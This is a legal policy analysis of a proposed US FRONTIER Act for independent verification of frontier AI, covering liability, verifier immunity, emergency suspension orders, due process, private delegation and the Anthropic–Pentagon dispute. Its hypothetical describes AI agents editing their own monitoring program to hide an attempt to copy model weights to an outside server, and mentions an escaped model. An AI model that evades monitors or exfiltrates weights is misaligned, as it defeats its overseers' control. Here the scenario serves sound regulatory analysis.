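The case for shielding developers from liability is weak when verification is compulsory, because they have to take part anyway. The FRONTIER Act gives developers no such shield, and it preserves generally applicable state laws, which should include ordinary negligence law. A developer could still tell a jury that it passed its assessment.

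A voluntary scheme could offer developers a benefit smaller than immunity, such as protection from punitive damages, the extra sums meant to punish a defendant. Since 2021, Connecticut has given this protection in many data breach lawsuits to companies that follow a recognized cybersecurity standard, except in cases of gross negligence or willful misconduct. A similar rule for AI would reward verified developers while still letting victims recover their actual losses. It might attract fewer companies than Ohio's presumption, but those it lost would include companies that wanted verification mainly to avoid paying victims.

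### State constitutions and the right to a remedy

Around 40 state constitutions guarantee people a legal remedy for their injuries or access to open courts. State courts differ widely in how they interpret these clauses. In *Kluger v. White* (1973), the Florida Supreme Court struck down a law that prevented many drivers from suing over minor damage to their cars. The court held that legislators could not abolish a long-established right to sue unless they provided a reasonable alternative or showed an overpowering public need.

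Ohio's constitution has a remedy clause too. In *Arbino v. Johnson & Johnson* (2007), the state's supreme court upheld limits on damages for pain and suffering, partly because injured people could still recover something. Under HB 628, a person who could prove only carelessness would recover nothing from a verified company. Ohio's constitution also forbids laws that limit the amount of damages for wrongful death. The state could argue that this ban doesn't apply because the bill changes what a family must prove and doesn't cap the amount. But the hospital case involves a death, so the family would have a serious constitutional argument.

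California has no comparable remedy clause, so SB 813's original defense was safer on this point. State remedy clauses don't bind Congress. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a federal limit on liability for nuclear accidents. The Court thought the law gave victims a fair substitute, because it guaranteed a large fund and Congress had promised to act if the fund ran out. If Congress shielded AI developers from liability, a compensation fund would make the law fairer and easier to defend.

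### Suing the verifier

The family might also sue the IVO for approving weak safeguards. Without a special statute, the family's chances would depend on the state and on whether anyone had relied on the approval. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California woman slipped in new shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal, and the court let her sue the magazine's publisher for carelessly endorsing the shoes. Patients are in a weaker position than she was because they never chose the model, but their families could argue that the IVO had taken on a job meant to protect the public.

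Courts have been more protective of company auditors, whose mistakes usually cause financial losses rather than deaths. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an auditor for mere negligence. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Two years later, Congress set a stricter rule for new stock offerings. If audited accounts in the offering documents contain a serious error, investors can recover from the auditor without proving that it meant to deceive them. The auditor can avoid liability by showing that it investigated reasonably.

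Auditing has survived this exposure. In 1999, Ernst & Young agreed to pay $335 million to shareholders of Cendant, whose accounts were fraudulent, and it remained one of the largest accounting firms.

The FRONTIER Act protects verifiers much more than *Ultramares* does. Under the U.S. House text, an IVO that was licensed when it made its assessment is immune from claims over losses from a catastrophic risk that materializes. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct". The hospital chain therefore could not recover anything from the IVO for its ruined computers, even if the IVO had lied.

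The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the PREP Act, a 2005 law that protects people who make or supply vaccines and other treatments in a public health emergency. Under *§ 247d–6d* of the U.S. Code, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without legal or factual justification, and in disregard of an obvious risk that made harm very likely to outweigh any benefit. An IVO that approved the safeguards after skipping half its planned tests might be reckless, but recklessness doesn't meet this definition.

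The family would also have to meet a higher standard of proof. In most civil cases, a plaintiff wins by showing that a claim is more likely true than not. The FRONTIER Act, like the PREP Act, requires clear and convincing evidence, which the Congressional Research Service (2006) describes as a higher burden. A juror who was 60% sure of willful misconduct would find for the family under the usual standard but for the IVO under the bill.

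Two other provisions make a lawsuit harder. An IVO that followed the bill and all the Under Secretary's rules and recommendations can't, as a matter of law, have committed willful misconduct. The family also can't demand the IVO's files until the IVO has had a chance to ask for a dismissal and the judge has ruled on any request. The family would therefore need to describe deliberate wrongdoing in its complaint before seeing the internal emails that might prove it.

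The comparison with emergency medicine is weak. The PREP Act applies only after an official declaration, and Congress created a fund to compensate people seriously injured by the treatments. The FRONTIER Act's immunity is permanent and has no compensation fund. Even though the PREP Act has a fund, the Congressional Research Service (2008) judged that the act restricted victims' recovery more severely than most federal laws that limit lawsuits.

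There is still a good reason for some protection. If an IVO earned $20 million a year from a client and could owe billions after one mistake, few organizations would apply for a license. But the bill protects IVOs in the wrong places:

- **Small disasters.** The immunity covers only catastrophic risks. If the attack had killed ten patients and done little other damage, it would have fallen below the bill's threshold, and the IVO might have had no immunity at all.
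- **Compliance auditors.** They get no immunity, although their task is easier and their fees are probably lower.
- **Critical reports.** A developer that lost customers after a bad report could still sue the IVO, because the loss wouldn't come from a catastrophe.

The last gap is the most worrying, because an IVO would have less to fear in court from approving a dangerous model than from criticizing a rich client. Congress should protect critical findings made in good faith. It could also let victims sue an IVO for gross negligence, with damages capped at perhaps ten times its yearly fee from that client. In the example, the cap would be $200 million, which is enough to encourage careful work but which an IVO might be able to insure against.

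### The breast implant cases

French courts have spent years deciding what a certifier owes to people who are not its clients. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. European law required an outside body to certify PIP's quality controls, and PIP used the German company TÜV Rheinland. PIP went bankrupt after the fraud came to light in 2010. It could not pay the women whose implants had leaked, so they sued TÜV, AP reports.

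A court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, and an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2015. France's highest court for civil cases, the Cour de cassation, revived the claim in 2018 and sent it to the Paris appeals court (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). Meanwhile, the European Union's Court of Justice had held in a German woman's case that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise inspections, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But if evidence suggests that a device breaks the rules, the certifier must do everything necessary to meet its obligations (Jones Day, 2019).

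The French cases then depended on whether TÜV had missed such evidence. An appeals court in Aix-en-Provence found an "obvious discrepancy" between the gel PIP had bought from its authorized supplier and the number of implants it had made. The court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), for a total of at least €39 million. In a later case the same court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

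In May 2023, the Cour de cassation rejected the argument by TÜV's lawyer that holding TÜV liable contradicted the European ruling. It also criticized an appeals court for finding that TÜV had no reason to make a surprise visit before September 2006. *Pourvoi n° Z 22-11.541* (2023) notes that the auditors had access to accounts showing that PIP had earlier bought too little authorized gel for its production, including none in 2004.

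A duty to follow up warning signs would suit AI verifiers. An IVO can't know every way a model might fail, but it can notice that a developer's AI agents completed a million tasks while the monitoring system logged only 600,000. Under such a duty, victims could hold the IVO responsible for ignoring the gap without treating its approval as a guarantee. Under the FRONTIER Act, victims of a catastrophe would probably recover nothing, because ignoring the gap would be careless or reckless at worst.

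The women waited a long time for an answer, partly because the courts disagreed about what a certifier had to check. A statute could avoid some of that delay by listing the records an IVO must compare and requiring it to explain any mismatch in its report.

### What insurers could add

An insurer that covers a developer loses its own money if a verifier is too lenient. It could offer lower premiums to developers with good reports, refuse to accept reports from careless verifiers, and send its own engineers to check. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866 when boiler explosions were common, similarly inspected the boilers it insured.

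Boiler accidents were frequent enough for the company to learn which precautions worked. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, and one faulty model could harm thousands of policyholders at once. Some insurers are trying to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

An insurer also has no financial reason to care about losses above its policy limit. If it must pay up to $500 million, a $1 billion disaster and a $1 trillion disaster cost it the same. Insurance can therefore help with ordinary accidents and smaller disasters, but it can't replace a public judgment about the worst ones.

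A broad safe harbor would weaken this extra check. A developer that owes victims nothing has little need for liability insurance, so no insurer would have a reason to question its certificate. A legislature can limit liability and still require insurance, as Congress has done for nuclear power. The owner of each American plant must buy private insurance, and after a serious accident the owners of all the reactors contribute to a shared fund. Together these provide about $16 billion. The FRONTIER Act's top tier has only about five companies, so an AI fund would need much larger contributions from each, but every developer would then have a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety.

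Legislators could also require verifiers to carry insurance, as France already does for the bodies it authorizes to certify medical devices, according to French Business Law. The requirement would make sense for an IVO only if victims could sue it. If the law makes almost every claim impossible, an insurer has little to cover and little reason to check the IVO's work.

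## What happens when a verifier finds a failure

Lawsuits mostly compensate people after a disaster. To prevent one, somebody has to make the developer act on a verifier's warning in time. The FRONTIER Act requires the largest developers to answer their IVO's warnings quickly, and it lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model when a catastrophe is imminent, but the government can do very little between those two steps.

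### A bad report, day by day

Suppose a very large developer uses AI agents to write much of its software. Its IVO finds that the agents can edit the program that monitors them. It recommends removing their access, which would slow the company's research for a month, and the developer puts this off. On day 60, the IVO discovers that an agent has just used the flaw to hide an attempt to copy a model's weights to an outside server. The U.S. House of Representatives text would produce a timetable like this:

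| Day | What happens | Rule in the bill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer and the Under Secretary receive the IVO's report | At least one report every six months |
| 14 | The developer replies that it will study the change next year | Reply due within 14 days |
| 21 | The IVO tells the developer that this is inadequate | Opinion due within 7 days |
| 30 | The developer sends the Under Secretary the opinion and a summary of the findings | Due within 30 days of the report |
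| 60 | The IVO decides that a catastrophe is imminent | |
| 63 | The IVO refers the matter to the Secretary | Due within 72 hours |
| 64 | The Secretary issues a provisional order suspending the agents | Lasts 45 days at most |
| 66 | The developer asks for a hearing | Within 10 days of the order |
| 96 | The Secretary rules against the developer after the hearing | Within 30 days of the request |
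| 100 | The Secretary issues a final order | Lasts 90 days and is renewable |
| 101 | The developer sues in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. | The court sets a schedule within 10 days |

The Secretary could choose a narrower order, such as one that kept the agents away from the company's code but let customers keep using the model. If a repair would end the danger, the order must describe that repair. The Secretary must withdraw the order once the developer meets its conditions or the danger passes, and must respond within 14 days to any request to withdraw it.

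Anyone bound by the order can be fined up to $10 million a day for violating it, and a willful violation can lead to ten years in prison. On day 65, the developer would therefore have good reason to make the repair it put off on day 14.

### The missing power to order a repair

Nobody could easily have forced the developer to make that repair before day 60. The bill's fine of up to $1 million a day applies to a developer that fails to respond to a report, but not to one that sends an inadequate reply on time. The public might not learn that the IVO had rejected the reply, because the developer has to publish the original report but not the later opinion.

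The Under Secretary could order another assessment to check whether the developer had fixed the flaw. That would only produce another report, which the developer could answer in the same way.

The government might be able to use another part of the bill, which requires a developer to follow its own frontier AI framework or face daily fines and a possible injunction. If the developer had promised in its framework that agents could not interfere with the monitoring program, it would break the law by leaving the flaw in place. However, it could remove the promise if it published its reasons within 30 days.

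The Under Secretary could try to prevent this by using the minimum requirements for frameworks to make every developer promise to adopt its IVO's corrections or equally effective ones. In their summary (Office of Rep. Trahan), the sponsors assume that frameworks must conform to these requirements, but the bill doesn't expressly require developers to follow them. A developer could also argue that Congress made the corrections only recommendations and that an agency can't make them binding. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts decide such questions without deferring to the agency's reading of the law.

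The bill also calls for regulations on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". The phrase is in the rules for licensing IVOs, so it probably concerns an IVO's own faults. Even if it covered developers, the bill sets no fine for breaking those regulations.

Bad publicity may persuade many developers to fix the failure anyway, and after a disaster a jury would judge a developer harshly for ignoring a warning. But a company in a close race with its rivals might accept those risks to avoid a month's delay.

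Fathom, which supports the bill, wants the government to have more tools to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent, but it doesn't specify which tools.

There are also good reasons to limit binding corrections. A compulsory correction based on a poor estimate of the risk could impose a month's delay. The developer may also know a cheaper repair that works as well. And since IVOs have a reason to report too much, making all their recommendations binding could subject the developer to too many minor orders. Rep. Jay Obernolte warned against "undermining American innovation" in his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*.

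Federal mine safety law offers a compromise. An inspector who finds a violation gives the mine's operator a deadline to fix it. If the operator misses the deadline without a good reason, the inspector can order people out of the affected area. The inspector has a separate power for cases of imminent danger.

Congress could add a similar middle step for AI. If an IVO found a developer's reply inadequate, it would tell the Under Secretary directly. The Under Secretary would have 30 days to hear both sides and could then order the correction or any alternative that reduced the risk as much. In the example, the order could arrive by day 51, before the agent tried to copy the weights. Because a government official would make the decision, this step would also reduce the constitutional problem of giving a private body power over a company.

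### How imminent is imminent?

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk only has to be a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm, so on a literal reading, any such risk that exists today is imminent, even if a disaster is unlikely for years.

The Secretary could then suspend almost any model with dangerous capabilities. That includes a model that had passed its IVO's assessment, because the Secretary doesn't have to find that the risk outweighs the benefits. A court would probably require more urgency, since otherwise the word "imminent" would add nothing.

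The literal reading would let the government act before day 60, but with a power designed for emergencies. A better law would add the power to order repairs and define "imminent" more narrowly. For example, it might require the Secretary to find a substantial chance of catastrophe before a repair order could take effect.

### Suspending a model before a hearing

The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process usually entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something important. The Supreme Court allows exceptions in emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous surface mine immediately, before a hearing was held. The government had to answer a mine owner's request for temporary relief within five days, and the owner could then go to court.

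The FRONTIER Act normally gives the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard before a provisional order. The Secretary can skip these steps only by explaining in writing why the danger is too urgent to wait for them. The basic procedure would therefore probably survive a challenge.

The delay before court review is harder to justify. In the example, the developer waits 36 days after the first order before it can ask a court for ordinary review. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a wait of up to 90 days for a decision on a bank official's suspension. But a grand jury had already indicted the official, which gave some independent assurance that the suspension was justified. The Secretary, by contrast, can suspend a model without any outside body's agreement.

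Worse, a provisional order might never get ordinary review, which has to wait for a final order. The Secretary could suspend a model for 45 days around an important product launch, let the order lapse and never have to defend the evidence in court. The bill bars a second provisional order on the same facts, but by then the launch would be over.

A developer that defied such an order could face prosecution, but a court might overturn the conviction. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the Supreme Court held that the government can't base a criminal conviction on an administrative order if the defendant never had a meaningful chance of court review. Congress could solve both problems by letting a developer ask a judge to pause a provisional order and requiring a ruling within, say, five days. The judge could examine sensitive evidence in private.

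At the hearing, the Secretary must show the developer all the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define this phrase, but federal contracting rules use it as the standard for temporarily suspending a contractor. There it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. Barring a contractor for longer requires a higher standard, a preponderance of the evidence, meaning the facts are more likely true than not.

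The lower standard makes sense for the first 45 days. But the same hearing supports the final order, and the Secretary can renew that order every 90 days on a new written finding without another hearing. The developer could challenge each renewal in court, where a judge would ask only whether the decision was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

Emergency orders can easily become routine. In May 2025, about a week before a Michigan coal plant was due to close, the Energy Department ordered it to stay open for 90 days. The department renewed the order in August and November. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) concludes that orders overriding planned plant closures differ significantly from historical practice and rest on "shaky legal ground".

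Congress should therefore require proof by a preponderance of the evidence for a final order, and a new hearing for each renewal. In the example, the Secretary could meet that standard by proving that the agent had tried to copy the weights and that the developer had not closed the gap. The Secretary would not have to prove that a disaster was more likely than not.

### Fines and the right to a jury

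The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for fraud through in-house proceedings. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because the government must sue in federal court to collect a fine, and the developer can demand a jury there. Under *Tull v. United States* (1987), the jury would decide whether the developer broke the law, and the judge could set the amount of the fine.

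A drawback of going to court is that the officials who understand AI would depend on the Justice Department to bring the case. State attorneys general who opt in could also sue over a missing reply, but only the U.S. Attorney General could enforce an emergency order.

A June 2026 Supreme Court ruling gives Congress another option. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million for mishandling customers' location data. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) explains that the Court upheld this procedure 8–1 because the order was not binding. If AT&T refused to pay, the government would have to prove its case to a jury from the beginning. Until then, the company owed no interest, and the FCC could not hold the unpaid fine against it in other proceedings.

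Congress could let the Under Secretary propose fines on the same terms. Developers might pay small ones without a trial, which would save time. The notice should state plainly that payment is optional until a court orders it. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) reports that Justice Thomas dissented because AT&T and Verizon had paid in the good-faith belief that they had to.

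Fines for violating an emergency order raise a harder question about the right to a jury. Once an order is final, the court that imposes the fine cannot reconsider whether the order was valid, so a jury could decide whether the developer kept running its agents, but not whether the agents were dangerous. In the FCC case, by contrast, the agency's findings had no effect at the later trial. Notice & Comment's *Finding Jarkesy's Limit* notes that the Court relied partly on the companies' explicit right to a jury before anyone could enforce the penalties.

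The government could reply that a suspension resembles an injunction, which judges have traditionally issued without a jury, and that the developer can challenge a final order in a separate case. The Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), when it upheld convictions for breaking wartime price controls that the defendants could have challenged, but only in a special court. The government would probably win on this point too, at least for final orders.

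### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Officials could also abuse an emergency power over AI for political ends. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon gives some idea of how officials might treat a developer that angered them, and how courts might respond.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatened on February 24 to designate the company a supply-chain risk unless it lifted these restrictions. He said the Pentagon might instead declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide its services.

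Three days later, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. In early March, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington.

In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in the California case, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The Pentagon's main fear was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it had no access to the models once the Pentagon was using them. Lin concluded that the company could readily have resolved the concern if the Pentagon had asked.

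Lin relied partly on a case about Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". Earlier that month Garcia (2026), writing for the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, had reversed a ruling for the Pentagon in that case. Lin read the decision as requiring the government to give notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply, unless it shows a particular need for urgency.

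In September, a different panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. The law behind that designation covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The government had dropped its claim about altering deployed models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates.

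The majority also found that notice after the decision satisfied due process, and that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, objecting that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

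Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

The D.C. Circuit would hear every appeal over an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, so it is the most important court for the Act. In its petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic complains that the majority excused missing procedural steps because taking them would not have changed the Secretary's decision. If judges took the same view of emergency orders, a Secretary of Commerce would lose little by skipping notice. Congress could provide that a provisional order is void if the Secretary skipped notice without a genuine emergency.

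The case also shows how slow an expedited lawsuit can be. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation but agreed to hear the case quickly, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Its decision still came 200 days after Anthropic sued. The Secretary of Commerce could have renewed a 90-day order twice in that time. The FRONTIER Act directs courts to act quickly but sets no deadline for a ruling.

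### What the exclusivity clause would stop

The FRONTIER Act makes its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Other laws would not authorize such a restriction unless they expressly mentioned this procedure. A developer could sue to stop an official who tried to get around it.

The clause would probably not have protected Anthropic. It applies only if imminent catastrophic risk is a substantial reason for the action, and the Pentagon's stated concern was that a supplier might make a military system fail. An official who wanted to punish a developer could cite another reason. The September ruling makes that easier. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the ruling may let the government use supply-chain law against American companies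 whose restrictions conflict with its needs. An official could also avoid the clause by citing a catastrophic risk that was not imminent, if some other law allowed action on that ground.

At the same time, the clause may stop officials from doing things they should be free to do, because it covers any action that limits a developer's deployment of a model. The Pentagon might have to wait for the Secretary of Commerce before it could stop using a model that it believed was about to cause mass deaths. The FBI might hesitate to shut down a developer's servers during an attack by an escaped model. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the bill doesn't explain how Commerce would work with the agencies that respond to such attacks.

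Congress could let any agency end its own use of a model and let law enforcement stop a crime in progress. It could also bar officials from cutting a developer off from private customers without clear authority from Congress, whatever reason they give. That ban would cover Hegseth's order to military contractors, which the government later conceded had no basis in any statute.

The emergency procedure is also open to abuse. The Secretary of Commerce is a political appointee who could choose the hearing officer and overrule the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary also appoints. Lin inferred a political motive partly from the Pentagon's inconsistency. The Pentagon had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential and kept negotiating with it after calling it a danger, but a more careful official might not leave such evidence.

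It would help to require a written opinion from the developer's IVO or a panel of independent experts before any final order. The Secretary could overrule the opinion but would have to give reasons. A judge could then compare the Secretary's explanation with the opinion of people who had examined the model.

A Secretary could also protect a politically friendly developer by doing nothing. The bill lets the Secretary act on an IVO's referral but doesn't require it, and under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) courts usually won't review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. Congress would hear about every emergency order within three days, but the bill doesn't require anyone to tell it about referrals the Secretary ignored. State attorneys general who opted in would receive the referral but could not suspend the model. Congress should require the Secretary to answer each referral in writing within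 a few days, explain any refusal to act, and send Congress a copy.

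## Whether private verifiers may hold public power

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO can warn the government about a dangerous model but can't stop the developer from using it. Congress might also want to let the IVO order a repair or block a release. That would give one private organization power over another, and the Constitution limits how much of that power Congress may grant.

### The coal cases

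The limit is called private nondelegation, and it comes mainly from two disputes about coal. A 1935 law let the largest coal producers negotiate wages and hours with miners, and those terms also bound smaller producers. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down this arrangement as "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". It objected that the law gave power to private businesses whose interests often conflicted with those of the competitors they were regulating.

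Congress tried again with boards of producers that only proposed minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) derives from this case the modern rule that a private body may assist a federal agency if the body is subordinate to the agency and the agency has authority over its work.

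An IVO is less likely than a coal producer to have a selfish interest in the outcome, because it doesn't compete with the developers it assesses. But it might work for a developer's rival, or hope to sell more assessments by finding more faults. The FRONTIER Act's conflict-of-interest rules would therefore help defend the law in court as well as protect the quality of the reports.

### Phone bills and racehorses

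The Supreme Court returned to the question in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Federal law makes telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service for people who would otherwise lack it. A private nonprofit estimates the fund's expenses and projects the companies' revenue, and the FCC uses these figures to set the companies' contributions. Challengers argued that the FCC rubber-stamped the nonprofit's work.

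The Court upheld the scheme [6–3, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*]. The agency's approval was enough, "regardless of how freely given", because the nonprofit's recommendations could not take effect without it. An Under Secretary with few experts could therefore routinely adopt an IVO's recommendations without violating this rule, though that might be poor oversight if the official approved them all without checking them.

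Horseracing has produced a harder case. In 2020 Congress let a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write national rules on doping and racetrack safety and enforce them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve the rules, but at first it could check only whether they were consistent with the law. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the Authority's policy. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down this arrangement in 2022. Congress then gave the FTC power to change the Authority's rules, and FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026) reports that all three appeals courts to consider the amended rulemaking system have accepted it.

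The courts still disagree about the Authority's enforcement powers. The Authority can investigate, issue subpoenas, impose fines and suspensions, and sue, all without asking the FTC first, though the FTC can review a penalty afterwards. After *Consumers' Research*, the Supreme Court told the appeals courts to reconsider, and two of them reached opposite results.

In December 2025 the Sixth Circuit again upheld the law in *State of Oklahoma v. United States*. It reasoned that the FTC could review penalties and could write rules requiring the Authority to get permission before acting. The challengers had attacked the whole law rather than a particular penalty, so they had to show that no application of it would be valid.

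Six months later, Duncan (2026) ruled for the Fifth Circuit in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that the enforcement powers are unconstitutional. In Duncan's view, FTC review comes too late because the investigation, the search and the fine have already happened. In one case, private investigators found two buckets of a newly banned substance that a veterinarian had left in a trailer. The Authority imposed a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban, and the FTC declined to review the case. Duncan compares the system to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop speeding drivers and write tickets, with the police reviewing the fines later. Duncan also rejects the Sixth Circuit's idea that the FTC could fix the problem by rule, because an agency can't change the division of power that Congress chose.

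The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold, and the Eighth Circuit had not issued its new decision when FBT Gibbons wrote in July. Parties from both decided cases have asked the Supreme Court for review, and so has the federal government, which defends the horseracing law. The Congressional Research Service reported that the petitions were still pending on September 8.

The D.C. Circuit took a middle course in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). FINRA is a private body that regulates stockbrokers under SEC supervision. It tried to expel a firm, Alpine, in a fast-track proceeding, and the expulsion would have put Alpine out of business before the SEC could review the decision. The court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had a chance to review the decision, but let the private proceeding continue. The ruling was only preliminary, and it depended on how irreversible the penalty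 was.

A developer based in Texas could probably challenge most of a verification law in the Fifth Circuit. Under the FRONTIER Act, only disputes over emergency orders must go to Washington. Until the Supreme Court resolves the circuit split, Congress should write the law to satisfy the Fifth Circuit's stricter test.

### Three clauses a drafter might write

Suppose a bill says the verifier "shall report its findings to the Under Secretary and recommend corrections." This is safe under all of these cases, because the verifier gives advice and a government official decides what to do with it.

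A second bill reads, "No developer may release a frontier model until a licensed verifier approves it." A court would probably strike down this clause if nobody can overrule the verifier. In *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust v. Roberge* (1928), the Supreme Court struck down a zoning rule that let a home for the elderly poor open only if the owners of most nearby property agreed. The neighbors could refuse out of selfishness or whim, and no official could review their decision.

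The bill's defenders would reply that companies already need private approval for some things. A company listed on a stock exchange, for example, must have a private firm audit its accounts. But a company that disagrees with its auditor can usually find another, while a developer might have only one or two IVOs to choose from.

An appeal to the Under Secretary would improve the clause but might not satisfy the Fifth Circuit, because the verifier's refusal would delay the release while the appeal was pending. A safer version would impose the same ten-day wait on every release. If the verifier recommended against the release, the Under Secretary could adopt the recommendation within the ten days, and otherwise the developer could go ahead. The verifier's view would have no legal force until an official accepted it. A release license would still have to comply with the First Amendment.

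The third bill would require developers to "follow the safety standards that licensed verifiers jointly publish." This is the closest to *Carter Coal* and the most likely to fail, since private organizations would be writing law. Congress could save it by letting the Under Secretary approve, reject or change each standard before it took effect. The same would have to apply to every new edition. If the law required developers to follow the latest version automatically, the verifiers could change developers' legal duties without government approval.

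### The FRONTIER Act, clause by clause

The U.S. House of Representatives text mostly resembles the first of these bills, but some of its clauses give private bodies more than an advisory role:

| What the private body does | Who makes the binding decision | Constitutional risk |
|---|---|---|
| An IVO proposes its methods and benchmarks | The Under Secretary, who must find every element adequate | Low |
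| An IVO recommends corrections | Nobody, since the developer may refuse | Low |
| An IVO reports a violation or an imminent danger | The Attorney General, a participating state attorney general or the Secretary of Commerce | Low |
| An IVO changes its methods after it gets a license | Unclear | Moderate |
| An IVO demands records and interviews | The IVO at first, then a court if the developer refuses | Moderate |
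| A compliance auditor demands records and interviews | The auditor at first, then a court | Moderate |

An IVO's referral works the same way as a provision in the horseracing law, under which the Authority can only "recommend" that the FTC take action against deceptive sales of horses. Duncan cites that provision as proof that Congress knew how to put the agency in charge when it wanted to.

The bill requires each IVO to explain how it will keep its methods up to date, but not to get approval for each change. If an IVO replaced its test for biological weapons with a much stricter one, it could in effect raise the standard on its own. The practical effect would be limited, because the developer wouldn't have to follow the IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary could prevent IVOs from raising the standard on their own by requiring them to submit major changes for approval.

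The right of access is the weakest point. Duncan treats investigations and subpoenas as government powers, and refusing an IVO's request for records would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day. However, the IVO can't impose or collect that penalty. Only the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general can sue for it, whereas the horseracing Authority can fine people and sue them itself. The Under Secretary can also revoke an IVO's license and order a new assessment at any time. These powers resemble some of the SEC's powers over FINRA, which Duncan contrasts with the FTC's weak position. The short official review of disputed requests, which would help with the Fourth Amendment, would also make clear that the government is in charge of compelling access.

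Compliance auditors raise the same problem more seriously. They have a similar right of access, also backed by daily penalties, but the government doesn't license them and can't remove a bad one. Their findings aren't binding, which may be enough for courts to uphold the clause. Congress could still strengthen it by letting the Under Secretary disqualify an auditor.

A challenger might argue that the bill as a whole goes too far because it gives the Under Secretary broad discretion and also allows reliance on private experts. The Fifth Circuit accepted a similar argument against the telecommunications fund. According to Inside Global Tech's *Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of the Universal Service Fund* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected that argument, reasoning that two lawful arrangements don't add up to an unlawful one.

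*Consumers' Research* is also a useful precedent for funding verification through a levy on developers. A private administrator could estimate the cost of next year's assessments, and the Under Secretary could set each developer's share. The Court did not require Congress to put a dollar limit on the telecommunications fund, so a verification levy probably wouldn't need one.

### How much Congress may leave to the agency

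Giving power to the Under Secretary raises a separate question, because only Congress may make federal law. Congress can let an agency fill in the details if the statute provides an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC's Universal Service Fund* notes that Congress must make clear both the general policy and the limits of the agency's authority. The statute's standards must also let courts and the public tell whether the agency has followed the law.

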